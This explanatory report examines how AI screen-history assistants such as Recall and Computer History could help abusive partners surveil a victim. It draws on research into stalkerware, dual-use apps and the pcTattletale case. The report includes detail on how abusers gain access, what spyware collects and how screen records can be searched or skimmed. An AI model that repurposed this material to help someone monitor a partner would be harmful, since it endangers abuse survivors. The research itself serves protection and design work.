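# AI Assistants That Record the Screen and Their Use in Partner Surveillance

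## Partner surveillance and assistants that record the screen

Partner surveillance is the monitoring of a current or former partner's communications, movements or activity without that person's free consent. People did this long before computers, by following a partner or opening their post, but phones, laptops and online accounts have made it easier. Screen-history assistants may make it easier still. These are AI features that continuously record what a person does on a computer, so that the person can find things they have seen before or the assistant can use the record as context. Anyone else who can open the record can also see what that person did.

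In a hypothetical case, a couple shares a home and a laptop with one account, and both know the password. One evening, while the man is out, the woman looks up a women's shelter, reads about what to bring and checks how to get there. She then closes the tabs and clears the browser history. A screen-history assistant has been running the whole time, and it has saved a separate entry for that half hour, with a time, a title and a short description. The next day, the man opens the assistant and asks what happened on the computer the night before.

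The couple is invented, but research on abuse repeatedly describes shared computers and partners who know the password and go through a device while its user is elsewhere. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' use of technology into three phases: physical control, escape and life apart. The woman in the example is still in the phase of physical control, so she can't easily replace the laptop, change the password or ask for her own sign-in without her partner noticing and wanting to know why.

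### Control and consent

Sharing a laptop is not abusive in itself. In *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, Levy and Schneier (2020) observe that couples share devices, accounts and passwords to run a household, save money or show trust, and that some people want their partner to know where they are. One person can also have mixed motives. A husband may check when his wife will be home so that he can start dinner, but also to make sure she hasn't gone near a particular house.

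Researchers who want to tell abuse from ordinary sharing look at the relationship as well as the act. Coercive control is a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting that takes away a partner's freedom of action. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) credit Evan Stark's 2007 work with shifting the study of partner violence from counting assaults to the victim's loss of liberty. On that view, a glance at a partner's screen is very different from a nightly inspection that the partner is afraid to refuse, even if both reveal the same web page.

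The word "free" in the definition of partner surveillance matters for the same reason. Chang and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to a scripted request modelled on real cases and on accounts that recur online. In the script, a woman has refused to let her boyfriend see her location. He says that if she loved him she would have nothing to hide, and she gives in and asks the chatbot to help her apologise. Her phone would show only that she had turned on location sharing herself. Similarly, the setting for a screen history doesn't show whether someone was pressured into turning it on.

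Partner surveillance is one form of technology-facilitated abuse, the use of devices, accounts or software to control, watch, harass or harm another person. Other forms include threatening messages and fake profiles. The equipment is mostly ordinary. Jason Nurse and Lisa Sugiura (2026) list Bluetooth trackers, wearable devices, smart speakers, smart glasses and apps. In *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers*, Khandkar, Turk and colleagues (2025) call surveillance by a partner the most prevalent form of technology-facilitated domestic abuse, a judgement they base on earlier studies rather than a survey of their own.

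### How common it is

There are good figures for partner violence but much poorer ones for partner surveillance. The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Violence against women* (2026) states that 24.7% of women aged 15 and over who have ever been in a relationship have suffered physical or sexual violence from a husband or male partner. The estimate comes from WHO's *Violence against women prevalence estimates, 2023*, which draws on population surveys from 168 countries and areas between 2000 and 2023. WHO's definition of partner violence includes controlling behaviour, but the 24.7% does not, so it leaves out a woman whose partner reads everything she types but has never been physically or sexually violent toward her. It also leaves out men. Levy and Schneier cite an estimate that nearly one in three women and one in six men experience abuse by a partner at some point.

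Refuge, the largest specialist domestic abuse charity in the UK, reported that referrals to its team for technology-facilitated abuse and "economic empowerment" rose by more than 62% in 2025, with the highest quarterly figure on record in the last three months of the year. The Independent gave the totals as 512 referrals in 2024 and 829 in 2025. Refuge later counted 967 referrals from April 2025 to March 2026, up from 542 in the previous twelve months. This period shares nine months with calendar year 2025, so the difference between 829 and 967 means that the team received 138 more referrals in the first quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2025.

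These figures count referrals to one British team, and they can rise because more people have heard of it. They also cover more than surveillance. Of the 967 survivors, 414 reported some form of economic abuse, such as debts that a partner had forced on them. None of the figures shows how often abusers use a computer's own history.

A record that a device makes for its owner can end up with someone else. In one case from the charity Refuge, a woman it calls Mina left her smartwatch behind when she fled. Her abuser got into the linked cloud accounts and found her at her emergency accommodation.

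### An attacker inside the home

Security engineers usually begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what that attacker can do and what the attacker wants. The attacker is usually a stranger, such as a criminal, a company, a government agency or a bored hacker. Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security. Together, the analyses covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat, but domestic abusers were almost entirely absent. Rosanna Bellini, who studies programmes for abusive partners, similarly argues that the designers of protections such as anti-phishing and fraud prevention mostly think of attackers who want money, and can overlook a partner who wants control.

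This kind of planning works less well against a partner, first because he is often in the same room. He can read the screen over her shoulder or watch her type the password. Two-factor authentication, which asks for a code from a second device, relies on an intruder not having her phone, but a partner may be able to read the code by glancing at its locked screen. Levy and Schneier cite a published incident in which a woman got past the fingerprint lock on her husband's phone by placing his hand on the reader while he slept.

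A partner also knows the account holder's personal history, which some identity checks rely on. Security questions ask for a mother's maiden name, a favourite teacher or a first pet, and banks ask for previous addresses. One of Facebook's backup checks asked users to identify people they knew from photographs. These checks distinguish the account holder from a stranger, but a long-term partner would pass most of them.

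Owning an account or setting up the household's devices can also give an abuser access. The person who pays for a family phone plan may be able to see data for everyone on it. Khandkar and colleagues describe a stereotypical abusive household in which one person sets up the router, cameras and smart assistants, and the others live with that setup. They add that end-to-end encryption, which keeps a message unreadable to everyone between sender and recipient, does not protect against someone holding the recipient's phone. An abuser who still lacks access can demand the password, and Levy and Schneier note that a website will very likely be unable to detect that someone is signing in under threat of violence.

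A jealous partner also has the time and motive to keep trying. Engineers often consider a defence good enough if breaking it takes more effort than the prize is worth, but jealous people don't weigh effort that way. Schneier remembers working through the combinations of a padlock at home as a child. Its four digits allowed 10,000 possibilities, enough to deter a burglar but not a child with a free day.

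Locking an intruder out at once is the right response to a stranger, but it can backfire against an abusive partner. Advocates sometimes advise a victim to leave the abuser's digital access in place, because cutting it off can provoke him to abuse her in other ways.

### The authenticated abuser

*A Stalker's Paradise*, by Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), did the most of any study to describe this attacker. Working with New York City's office on domestic violence, the researchers held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals, including case workers, social workers, lawyers and police officers. Participants often feared "hacking", but the methods they described were mostly simpler.

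| How the abuser had access | Participants who described it (of 89) |
|---|---|
| Bought and paid for the victim's device | 20 |
| Controlled the victim's account, often through a family plan | 27 |
| Had the password from a time when the relationship was good | 28 |
| Went through the device while the couple lived together | at least 16 |
| Got into accounts remotely, typically by guessing passwords or security answers | 26 |

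By comparison, 15 participants suspected that an abuser had put spyware on a device, and the study includes reports of three cases in which someone had confirmed it. Few participants could check, so the true number may be higher.

The counts show which routes are common enough to come up repeatedly, but they are not rates, because a social worker with a hundred clients counts the same as a survivor describing her own marriage. All the survivors were women, most of the relationships were heterosexual, and all but one of the survivors who reported their living situation had stopped living with the abuser. The study therefore learned about women who still live with their abusers, like the woman at the shared laptop, mainly from the memories of women who no longer did and from professionals who had worked with such women.

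From these accounts, Freed and colleagues drew the idea of a "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface), an abuser who can answer the password or PIN prompt or force the victim to answer it. He then has the same privileges as she does. He doesn't use forensic tools or exploit a software flaw to gain deeper access. Leonie Tanczer, a security researcher at University College London, used the same term for the common abuser in ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims*, which also noted that many newer devices come set up as communal rather than private tools. A plainer name is "authenticated abuser", meaning someone who gets in through the ordinary interface with a known, guessed or demanded password or PIN, or on a device that is already unlocked.

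This abuser is "bound" in the sense that he can do only what the menus and buttons allow, so the designer of the interface partly decides how much he can learn. Freed and colleagues give the example of an app that shows the user's recent locations on its welcome page. The feature may be of little use to the user, but it is very useful to someone who has picked up her phone, and he can see the locations without exploiting a security flaw. A new feature can therefore let an authenticated abuser do more even if his skill and access stay the same.

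### What a screen history might add

Microsoft's Recall and OpenAI's Computer History are screen-history assistants that start only after someone opts in. Recall periodically saves images of the screen, called snapshots, and lets the user search them in everyday language, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*. Computer History replaced Chronicle, an earlier OpenAI feature that used screenshots. 9to5Mac reported that Computer History instead logs clicks, typing and switches between apps. IT Brief New Zealand described the result as a timeline of titled text summaries, grouped by day and time.

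Some assistants read the screen when the user asks them to. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that a user of ChatGPT's desktop app can call up a plugin within a chat and have it read what is on the screen, for example to find the categories that are over budget in a spreadsheet. A screen-history assistant instead gathers material before anyone has a question and keeps it for later, including material that nobody would have thought to ask about.

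It isn't obvious how much this helps an abuser. A man who can open his partner's assistant can usually open her email as well. Freed and colleagues heard of abusers who read messages, went through devices to see whom a partner had been in contact with, and tracked her through automatic cloud backups. Levy and Schneier mention browser history on a shared computer as an established way to keep track of a partner. Abusers can also monitor a partner from a distance with stalkerware, software for secretly monitoring another person's device. For someone who already has all of these, another log may be just one more place to look.

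But those older methods have gaps. Browser history covers only one program, and she can clear it. Reading over her shoulder requires him to be there, and searching her device by hand takes time and some idea of what to look for. He has to get stalkerware onto her device, whereas a screen history may already be there because she found it useful for work. A single record that covers many programs and the hours when he was out, and that he can search by asking a plain question, could close several of those gaps. Whether it does, and what it would add to the methods abusers already have, depends on what these assistants record, who can open the record, and whether the person recorded can find and remove it safely.

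## What stalkerware does and how abusers use it

Since 2018, researchers have studied partner surveillance tools by searching for them as a jealous partner would, counting installations, examining how the apps work and reading forums where people trade advice on spying. Their results are a baseline for judging whether a screen history makes abuse easier. It does so only if it gives an abusive partner something these tools don't, or gives it with less effort.

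Nearly all of these measurements are of Android phones, whereas screen-history assistants run on computers. Researchers chose Android because most of the stalkerware market is there. Vendors sell mainly through their own websites, and Android lets people install apps from outside the official store. At the time of the market survey in *No Privacy Among Spies* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2023), an iPhone would run such software only after someone had removed Apple's built-in restrictions, and one popular guide to doing that had 41 steps.

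### Purpose-built stalkerware

Liu and colleagues decompiled 14 leading Android stalkerware apps, turning the finished programs back into readable code, and traced how each one carried out its functions. To check their understanding, they built the same functions into their own app and ran it on a test phone.

| Function | Apps that have it (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Read text messages, call logs and contacts, and track location | 14 |
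| Get at data inside other apps, such as WhatsApp messages or typing | 14 |
| Use the camera without showing anything on the screen | 12 |
| Record calls without the owner noticing | 10 |
| Take screenshots | 9 |
| Hide or disguise the app's icon | 13 |
| Make the app harder to remove | 11 |
| Restart after the phone has shut the app down or rebooted | 14 |

Screenshots are one of the less common functions of stalkerware, presumably because an app that can already read messages and log typing has less need for them. An AI assistant that logs clicks and typing or writes summaries, instead of saving snapshots, may therefore still hold most of what an abusive partner wants to know.

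The abuser needs the phone in his hands once, to install the app and grant it permissions. Android's permission prompts are meant to protect the owner from intrusive apps, but here the abuser answers them. From then on, the app sends what it collects to the vendor's server, and he reads it on a website from his own computer. Many of the apps also let him use that website to record the room or take a screenshot remotely.

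Liu and colleagues put the usual price of stalkerware at $30 to $100 a month. *Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025), by the security software testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, describes an industry with subscriptions, technical support and affiliate programmes that pay people to bring in customers. Vendors typically warn customers that they must get permission from the person monitored, but design the app so that this person won't find it. AV-Comparatives calls these warnings "largely meaningless".

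Vendors put much less work into guarding the data than into collecting it. Four of the 14 apps sent at least some of it over connections that someone on the same network could intercept. Six kept photos, recordings or live video at web addresses that opened without a login, although three of them used addresses that were hard for an outsider to guess. One app let any customer fetch any other customer's data. Three left images online after the customer had deleted the account, and a fourth collected data during free trials and kept it even if the customer never paid to see it. Liu and colleagues wrote to all the affected vendors in June 2022 and had received no reply three months later. People other than the abuser may therefore be able to see data from a woman's phone if it has stalkerware on it.

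### Apps with a legitimate purpose

Many abusers don't use stalkerware at all. They use dual-use software, which has a legitimate purpose but also lets one person monitor another. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025), a study of Android's own defences against stalkerware, gives the example of an app for finding a lost phone, which can also be used to locate a partner.

For *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues searched the web and app stores as an abuser might, and used machine learning to sort the results. They identified several hundred apps that someone could use against a partner. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were dual-use, with a stated purpose such as child safety or theft protection. Some developers of dual-use apps knowingly used advertisements, blog posts and customer support to attract people who wanted to spy on a partner. The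 searches also turned up many tutorials, videos and question-and-answer pages on how to do it.

This survey covered what was available in 2018, not what abusers had installed. Simple location tracking can cause severe harm. Chatterjee and colleagues quote an account of an abusive partner who tracked a woman's phone to a building, kicked in the front door and reached the lobby.

In *The Many Kinds of Creepware Used for Interpersonal Attacks* (2020), Roundy, Mendelberg and colleagues studied anonymised lists of the apps on more than 50 million Android devices, provided by the security company Norton. They use "creepware" to mean apps whose main use is to let an ordinary person attack another, whether by spying, harassment or impersonation. They began with 18 known surveillance apps and looked for others that tended to appear on the same phones.

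Their method, CreepRank, gives each known app a score of 1 and every other app 0. Each phone takes the score of the worst app on it, and each app then takes the average score of the phones that carry it. The program rescales the results and repeats these steps until the ranking settles. Done naively, this goes wrong for rare apps: a harmless game that happens to sit on two phones, both with spyware, gets a perfect score. A final formula therefore pulls rare apps down. In the simple case where *k* of an app's *n* phones also carry known spyware, the score is

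$$\frac{k + 0.09}{n + 185.09}$$

The game on two phones now scores about 0.01, while an app on 2,000 phones, half of them with spyware, scores about 0.46. The correction reduced the number of apps unrelated to attacks or defence among the 1,000 highest-ranked from 857 to 143.

NYU's *Meet the "Creepware" Lurking in your Devices* labels 372 of 857 relevant apps as surveillance. Of these, 128 monitored social media, 90 tracked location and 89 monitored many things at once. Only five were mainly for capturing the screen, though some of the apps that monitored many things may do it too. The paper reports that Google removed 813 apps from its store because of the team's findings.

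The most useful finding for dual-use software was which apps were installed on the same phones. "Cell Tracker" was advertised mainly for child safety, yet it was often installed alongside "Cheating Spouse" and "Boyfriend Tracker Free". "Family Locator for Android" was previously called "GirlFriend Cell Tracker". This evidence is circumstantial because Norton's data recorded installations, not how people used the apps. The data also covered only people with Norton's security app, and Roundy and colleagues point out that many survivors can't afford it or don't know much about digital security.

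Overt spyware has become harder to distinguish from other monitoring apps. Maier, Tanczer and Klausner trace part of the change to 2014, when US prosecutors indicted the makers of the spyware app StealthGenie. Some vendors then stopped advertising to people with "cheating partners" and began marketing their apps for monitoring children and employees. Their paper *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) compares 20 parental control apps from Google's store with 20 that parents have to "sideload", or install from the vendor's website. The researchers found the apps using search phrases that a worried parent might use, and tested them between May and November 2024.

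| | Sideloaded apps (20) | Apps from Google's store (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised name | 17 | 0 |
| No feature specific to parenting, such as time limits or content filters | 5 | 0 |
| Average number of permissions that Android classes as dangerous | 21 | 11.8 |
| Keylogging, remote camera use or screen recording | Offered by some | Offered by none |
| Visible signs of monitoring, such as reminders or a permanent icon | Largely absent | 17 |

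Twelve of the sideloaded apps also advertised that they could monitor dating apps such as Tinder and Hinge, which require users to be at least 18. Maier and colleagues reasonably suspect that this feature is for watching adults, although a parent might want it if a teenager had lied about her age.

Someone looking for a way to protect a child can end up with software that disguises itself as part of the phone's system. An abuser can also get much of what he wants from an undisguised app in Google's store. Life360, a family location app with more than 100 million downloads, appears on the list of stalkerware indicators that Maier and colleagues used for their comparison.

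### Why dual-use software matters more here

According to *Comparing User Perceptions of Anti-Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality* (2022), dual-use apps make up most of the stalkerware found in consultations at technology clinics, where trained helpers check survivors' devices.

Ordinary apps that abusers misuse, such as phone finders, are also more like a screen-history assistant than purpose-built stalkerware is. Purpose-built stalkerware is designed for secrecy, and a store can ban it or a scanner can delete it without depriving anyone of something useful. Many people willingly use an assistant from Microsoft or OpenAI to find a document they read last week. Nobody can withdraw it because some partners misuse it, any more than they could withdraw phone finders. According to *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024), the difference between acceptable and abusive use "lies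 in consent". Software has no good way of measuring consent.

Most of the dual-use store apps that Maier and colleagues tested showed the user that monitoring was going on. This helps protect someone whose partner is spying in secret. It does little for a woman whose partner has told her to leave the app on, or for one who sees a familiar icon on her own laptop and thinks of the app as hers.

### How well security software finds it

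Chatterjee and colleagues tested anti-virus and anti-spyware tools available in 2018 on the apps they had collected. All of the tools failed to treat dual-use apps as a threat. This was understandable from a programmer's point of view, since a scanner that flagged every family locator would annoy families that had chosen to use one.

Detection of the more blatant products has improved since then, but unevenly. In tests by Maier and colleagues, Google Play Protect, the scanner built into most Android phones, flagged 13 of the 20 sideloaded apps. The vendors of 17 of the 20 told customers to turn the scanner off. Even a perfect scanner offers little protection if the abuser has physical access to the phone and can disable it.

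In the newest comparison, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and AV-Comparatives tested Android security apps against stalkerware in August and September 2025. CyberInsider's *Android's default security tool fails to detect most stalkerware apps* reports that some vendors had improved but that some popular products missed nearly half of the samples. So a clean scan is weak evidence that a phone is free of stalkerware.

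Experts don't fully agree on which apps a scanner should flag. Maier and colleagues checked their 20 sideloaded apps against two public lists. TinyCheck, a detection tool that some women's shelters use, listed eight as stalkerware. The list kept by Echap, a French collective that works against sexual violence, included 16. Echap also flags dual-use apps, while TinyCheck appears to be stricter, but neither publishes its criteria in enough detail to explain the difference. Any count of stalkerware therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

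The same problem affects estimates of how common stalkerware is. Roundy and colleagues found that 107 broad surveillance apps had reached 172,000 Norton customers in 2017. Their data for that year covered 27.7 million devices, so the share was about 0.6% if each customer had one device. That figure could overstate partner surveillance, because some of those customers were parents or people tracking their own phones, or understate it, because it leaves out narrower tools such as location trackers. Liu and colleagues cite Norton's finding that the number of devices with spyware rose by 63% between September 2020 and May 2021. In 2025, AV-Comparatives described stalkerware as still common in abuse cases, citing reports from shelters and researchers, but gave no rate.

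Stalkerware scanners would not detect a partner reading an AI assistant's screen history, because the assistant is a legitimate program from a known company and the partner has the right password. A survivor who suspected surveillance could get a clean result from even one of the better scanners while her partner continued to read the record.

### What an abuser needs from a tool

Most of what researchers know about abusers' methods comes from survivors and the people who help them. In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) instead studied five online forums where people discussed monitoring a partner. Three of the forums were devoted to infidelity, a relevant topic because earlier research had identified suspicion of cheating as a leading trigger for violence in heterosexual couples.

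People on these forums recommended hidden voice recorders, location trackers, keyloggers, shared phone plans and synced cloud accounts, as well as spyware. Some advised confronting the partner or tricking her into handing over access, and others suggested hiring a private investigator. The researchers sorted these methods partly by whether they required physical access to the partner or her devices. In some threads, regulars helped a newcomer who described a suspicion develop a more invasive plan, while in others they talked him down. Forum members are a self-selected group who see themselves as the wronged party, so their posts show which methods circulate but not how often abusers in general use each one.

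The forums and the studies of apps suggest that a tool's appeal to abusers depends largely on how often they need physical access to the device. Stalkerware requires access to the phone once, and a shared cloud account may require none once the abuser knows the password. Searching a partner's phone by hand requires access every time. A screen history stored only on a laptop would also require access each time, but a single viewing could cover many days. Returning to the laptop may be easy for an abuser who lives in the same home.

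Remote viewing matters more once the couple has separated. It is the main feature people get for the $30 to $100 a month that stalkerware costs. It is also why a tracker or a synced account is so useful to a man who no longer knows where his former partner lives. An ordinary record on a laptop does not help him find out unless he can also open it from somewhere else.

Stalkerware is often less hidden than its vendors advertise. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* draws on interviews with domestic abuse support groups and finds that the person under surveillance often knows about the stalkerware but leaves it in place for fear of retaliation. Some abusers deliberately tell their partners about it. This fits with coercive control, since a woman who knows that her partner reads everything may stop calling her sister without his having to forbid it. Other abusers want to monitor their partners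 secretly. If a woman has turned on a screen-recording assistant herself, such an abuser doesn't have to hide the tool, only the fact that he reads its history.

Most abusers have no technical training, so the skill a tool requires also matters. Stalkerware vendors offer installation guides and customer support, and forum members provide further help, but an abuser still has to find a product, pay for it, get past the phone's warnings and learn to use the website. Freed and colleagues found that guessing a password or picking up an unlocked phone was far more common than using spyware. An assistant that answers plainly worded questions would require no more skill than those methods. It also costs nothing extra if it is already on the household computer, whereas the 11 parental control apps that Maier and colleagues had to buy cost between €23.28 and €59.99 each.

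These researchers counted functions, installations and recommendations, but did not measure how long abusers spend reviewing what they collect. An assistant could make the most difference at this stage, because reading thousands of messages and location points is a lot of work, even for someone with a strong motive. A tool that condensed them into a few lines a day would remove work that existing products leave to the customer.

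### pcTattletale

The closest precedent for a partner getting hold of someone's screen history is pcTattletale, which ran on Windows computers and Android phones. Bryan Fleming ran the company from Michigan. The software secretly took screenshots of the device and uploaded them to the company's cloud storage, and customers could log in to a website to watch them in sequence, much like a video. The company advertised it for monitoring children and employees, but also to people who thought their spouse was cheating.

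It thus recorded the screen of an ordinary computer, whatever programs the person used, whereas most of the phone apps above collect messages, calls and locations separately. A screenshot also captures things the person never typed or sent, such as a half-read article, a map of the route to a friend's house, or what other people have written to her.

In September 2021, the news site Motherboard reported that the security researcher Jo Coscia had found a serious weakness in how the company stored these images. Anyone with a screenshot's web address could view the image without logging in, and the addresses followed a pattern that outsiders could try to guess. A woman whose husband was monitoring her could therefore have had her bank balance, medical results and private messages exposed to strangers as well as to him.

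The company's security was no better by May 2024. Another researcher, Eric Daigle, found a flaw that exposed recent screenshots from devices running the software, and got no useful response when he tried to warn the company. TechCrunch reported that the software was on the check-in computers of at least three Wyndham hotels in the United States, where it captured guests' names and reservation details. The guests had never used those computers, but the software recorded their information because a clerk had their bookings open. It would record emails from a survivor's sister or lawyer in the same way if they appeared on her screen.

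Within days, a hacker broke into the company's systems, defaced its website and posted links to a large amount of internal data. The breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned counted about 139,000 accounts in the leaked data. Fleming told TechCrunch that pcTattletale was finished and that he had deleted everything on its servers because the breach could have exposed his customers. He later pleaded guilty to federal charges over the business.

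Breaches of this kind depend on a vendor storing many people's screen captures in one place. An assistant that kept its record only on the user's own machine would avoid that risk, but a person could still use it to watch what someone else had done on the computer, which is what pcTattletale's customers paid for.

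## How an assistant captures and indexes screen activity

Customers of pcTattletale watched screenshots in sequence, so finding one web page could mean playing through hours of images. A screen-history assistant also records the screen, but it processes the recording so that someone can find the page by asking for it. After something triggers a capture, software extracts the text and puts it into an index or a written summary, which the assistant searches when someone asks a question. Along the way, the assistant deletes some of what it has collected. How a product carries out these steps affects how much a partner could learn from it the next day.

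### From the screen to an answer

Recall captures the screen on a timer, every few seconds according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context*. Chronicle, which OpenAI added to its coding assistant Codex in April 2026, also took screenshots periodically. Computer History instead logs user actions as they happen, as interaction events with no image attached.

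Suppose the woman in the earlier example spends five minutes reading a shelter's list of things to bring, without touching the keyboard or mouse. An assistant that takes a screenshot every five seconds could produce 60 nearly identical pictures of the list. One that logs events might record little more than the click that opened the page. That could still be enough for her partner to learn what she opened, because the log also includes text from the screen around the click.

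Those words come from the Mac's accessibility framework, which is designed to let tools such as screen readers for blind people read what a window contains. Apps describe their contents to the framework as text. *Dear diary*, an explainer by the security company Kaspersky, lists what Computer History can pick up this way: window titles, blocks of text, image captions, the names of buttons the user clicks, and text as the user types it. A message that she drafts and then deletes without sending might therefore leave a trace.

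The feature can't capture images. For a video, it records the title, the site name and the description. For photos, it records the file and folder names. For a video call, it records only the title of the meeting window, unless live captions are on, in which case it also records the captions. A snapshot would show the photos themselves and the faces on the call. Both Recall and Computer History skip private browsing windows and let the user exclude particular apps and websites.

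Software extracts the words from a screenshot using optical character recognition (OCR), the same technique that makes a scanned letter searchable. Computer History mostly doesn't need OCR because the accessibility framework already supplies text.

From here the designs split. Recall builds an index that points back to the original snapshots, and Microsoft describes part of it as a vector database. A vector here is a list of numbers that a model calculates from some text or an image, in such a way that things with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software calculates a vector for the search phrase too, then looks for snapshots whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

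$$\text{similarity}(q, s) = \frac{q \cdot s}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert}$$

Here *q* is the vector for the search phrase and *s* is the vector for a snapshot. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two, the first for housing and the second for cooking. If the phrase "somewhere safe to stay" has the vector (0.9, 0.1), a snapshot of a shelter's website at (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.97 and a snapshot of a recipe at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.22. The shelter's page comes up first even if it contains none of the words in the search. A man who suspects that his partner is planning to leave can therefore find the page without knowing the shelter's name or that she looked for one.

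Chronicle and Computer History write summaries instead. Chronicle ran a temporary Codex session in the background and gave it selected screenshots, the text extracted from them, file locations and times, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Chronicle*. The session turned these into memory files, which are stored summaries of past activity. Computer History does much the same with interaction events. The Apple news site MacStories tried it the day after launch, and its *Hands-On with Computer History* reports a new summary every ten minutes.

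In the last step, the user searches Recall and looks through the snapshots it returns. By default, Recall's home page also draws on recent snapshots and app use, so someone who opens it may see something of interest before typing anything. The location app that Freed and colleagues described had the same weakness.

With Computer History, ChatGPT answers a question by reading the relevant memory files. OpenAI's example is asking it to find yesterday's planning document, and 9to5Mac mentions asking for a summary of the day's work. The MacStories reviewer asked what he had been working on that day and about his conversation with a colleague, and got concise, correct answers to both. The second question is the more worrying one, because someone else at the same keyboard could just as easily ask about the user's conversation with a sister or a lawyer.

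### How the designs differ

| | Recall | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Snapshots | Screenshots | Interaction events and text from the screen |
| Where processing happens | On the PC | On OpenAI's servers | On OpenAI's servers |
| How long it keeps the raw material | Until storage fills up or a time limit chosen by the user runs out | 6 hours | Up to 48 hours |
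| How long it keeps written summaries | Doesn't rely on them | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them |
| Who can open the lasting record | Someone who passes the Windows identity check for that account | Anyone using the unlocked Mac account, and other programs on it | Anyone using the unlocked Mac account, and other programs on it |

Press coverage of Chronicle focused on where screenshots are processed (the second row). The Next Web contrasted Chronicle, which sends screenshots to OpenAI's servers, with Recall, which processes them on the computer. OpenAI responded that it did not keep the screenshots after processing, unless the law required it to, and did not train its models on them. Where the processing happens matters little for someone whose partner uses the same computer, because all three products leave the finished record on that computer.

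Retention matters more for her. When Recall's snapshots reach the maximum storage size, Windows deletes the oldest ones, and the user can also set a time limit. If the couple use the laptop heavily, a snapshot from last spring may well be gone by autumn. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Computer History deletes its raw events within two days but keeps its memory files on the Mac until the user deletes them. Computer History can therefore end up with a longer record than Recall.

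OpenAI wrote that screenshots older than six hours would be deleted "while Chronicle is running", which suggests that old ones could stay on a Mac if the user paused or closed it. Computer History's 48-hour deletion period is a maximum, and Kaspersky reports that the app deletes events as soon as it has summarised them. OpenAI has since retired Chronicle, but its memories were ordinary files on the computer, so some probably remain on Macs whose owners have forgotten about them.

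None of these three products records sound, but Screenpipe, an open-source alternative, captures both the screen and audio continuously and processes them on the computer. The Next Web gives its price as $400 for a lifetime licence. A screen history contains what other people write to the user. A microphone could also record people nearby, such as someone on a phone call in the same room or a child talking, when nobody is at the keyboard.

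Even without sound, these assistants copy material that belongs to other people. Kaspersky notes that someone who sends a self-destructing message cannot know whether the recipient's computer has copied it. A woman's friend might use disappearing messages because she knows the woman's partner reads her chats. The message would vanish from both messaging apps, but a description of it could remain in the assistant's history on the woman's laptop.

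### How much it collects

When Microsoft announced Recall in 2024, it said the feature would save a snapshot every five seconds if the screen had changed. It also said a computer with 256 gigabytes of storage would set aside 25 gigabytes, enough for about three months of snapshots.

One snapshot every five seconds is 720 an hour. For a person who uses the computer six hours a day, the maximum is

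$$720 \times 6 = 4{,}320 \text{ snapshots a day}$$

and over 90 days of daily use it is

$$4{,}320 \times 90 = 388{,}800 \text{ snapshots}$$

If 25 gigabytes held 388,800 snapshots, each would average about 64 kilobytes. That is very small for a legible image of a whole laptop screen, so the true number of snapshots is probably well below this maximum. At an illustrative average of 250 kilobytes per snapshot, 25 gigabytes would hold 100,000.

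At the maximum rate, 100,000 snapshots would cover only 23 days. For them to cover three months, Recall would have to save about 1,100 a day, or about one every 19 seconds. That rate is plausible for someone who often stays on the same page.

Computer History produces more entries, but each one is much smaller. Kaspersky cites tests by digital forensics researchers in which two hours of normal use generated about 3,500 events, or about one every two seconds. The table is based on the assumption that this rate and the ten-minute summaries MacStories saw continue all day.

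| Period of use | Recall snapshots (maximum) | Computer History events | Computer History summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 1,440 | 3,500 | 12 |
| One six-hour day | 4,320 | 10,500 | 36 |
| 90 such days | 388,800 | Mostly deleted by then | 3,240 |

If the assistant captured snapshots at the maximum rate, a man viewing one per second would need 72 minutes to get through each day's snapshots. Reading the raw events would be even more tedious, since a single event may record only a button click. Few people would read 10,500 of them, although some of the forum members Tseng and colleagues studied might try. But he could read 36 titles in a couple of minutes.

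### What a summary changes

Each summary opens with a title, a description and a list of the apps in use, followed by a fuller account. The entry that MacStories examined ran to just under 700 words for ten minutes of work. At that length, a six-hour day would produce about 25,000 words, which would take well over an hour to read. Kaspersky's estimate that a nosy relative could read someone's diary in five minutes is reasonable if the relative reads only the titles and descriptions or asks ChatGPT a few questions, but not if they read the full text.

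Anyone who looks can still find the detail, though. The MacStories entry named the document the reviewer was editing, the website he consulted and the colleague he had briefly messaged with. It also recorded that he had queued an image for upload, but that no completed upload had appeared by the end of the ten minutes. An entry could similarly describe an unfinished application for a flat or a half-completed form on a lawyer's website.

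Summarising also loses information. A snapshot shows the exact words of an email, while a summary may record only that the user replied to someone about a delivery. A page she had open for 20 seconds might not appear at all. Recall would be more useful to a partner who wants to read her messages word for word, and her email account would be more useful still.

On the other hand, summaries contain guesses. The entry about the MacStories reviewer noted that he had opened ChatGPT's settings and added that this was "likely related" to the article he was writing. That guess was harmless and probably right, but a model will sometimes be wrong about why someone did something. If a woman looks up divorce law for a friend, the summary might describe her as researching a divorce. A jealous partner who reads this timestamped statement may not consider that software inferred the reason. No study has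 measured how often these summaries get a person's purpose wrong, so it's hard to judge how serious this risk is.

Summaries also last longer than the events they describe. If the assistant on the shared laptop was Computer History, the events from the woman's half hour would disappear automatically within two days, but the memory file describing it would still be there months later. OpenAI lets users delete single entries, or everything from the last ten minutes, hour or day, but she can do this only if she knows the record exists.

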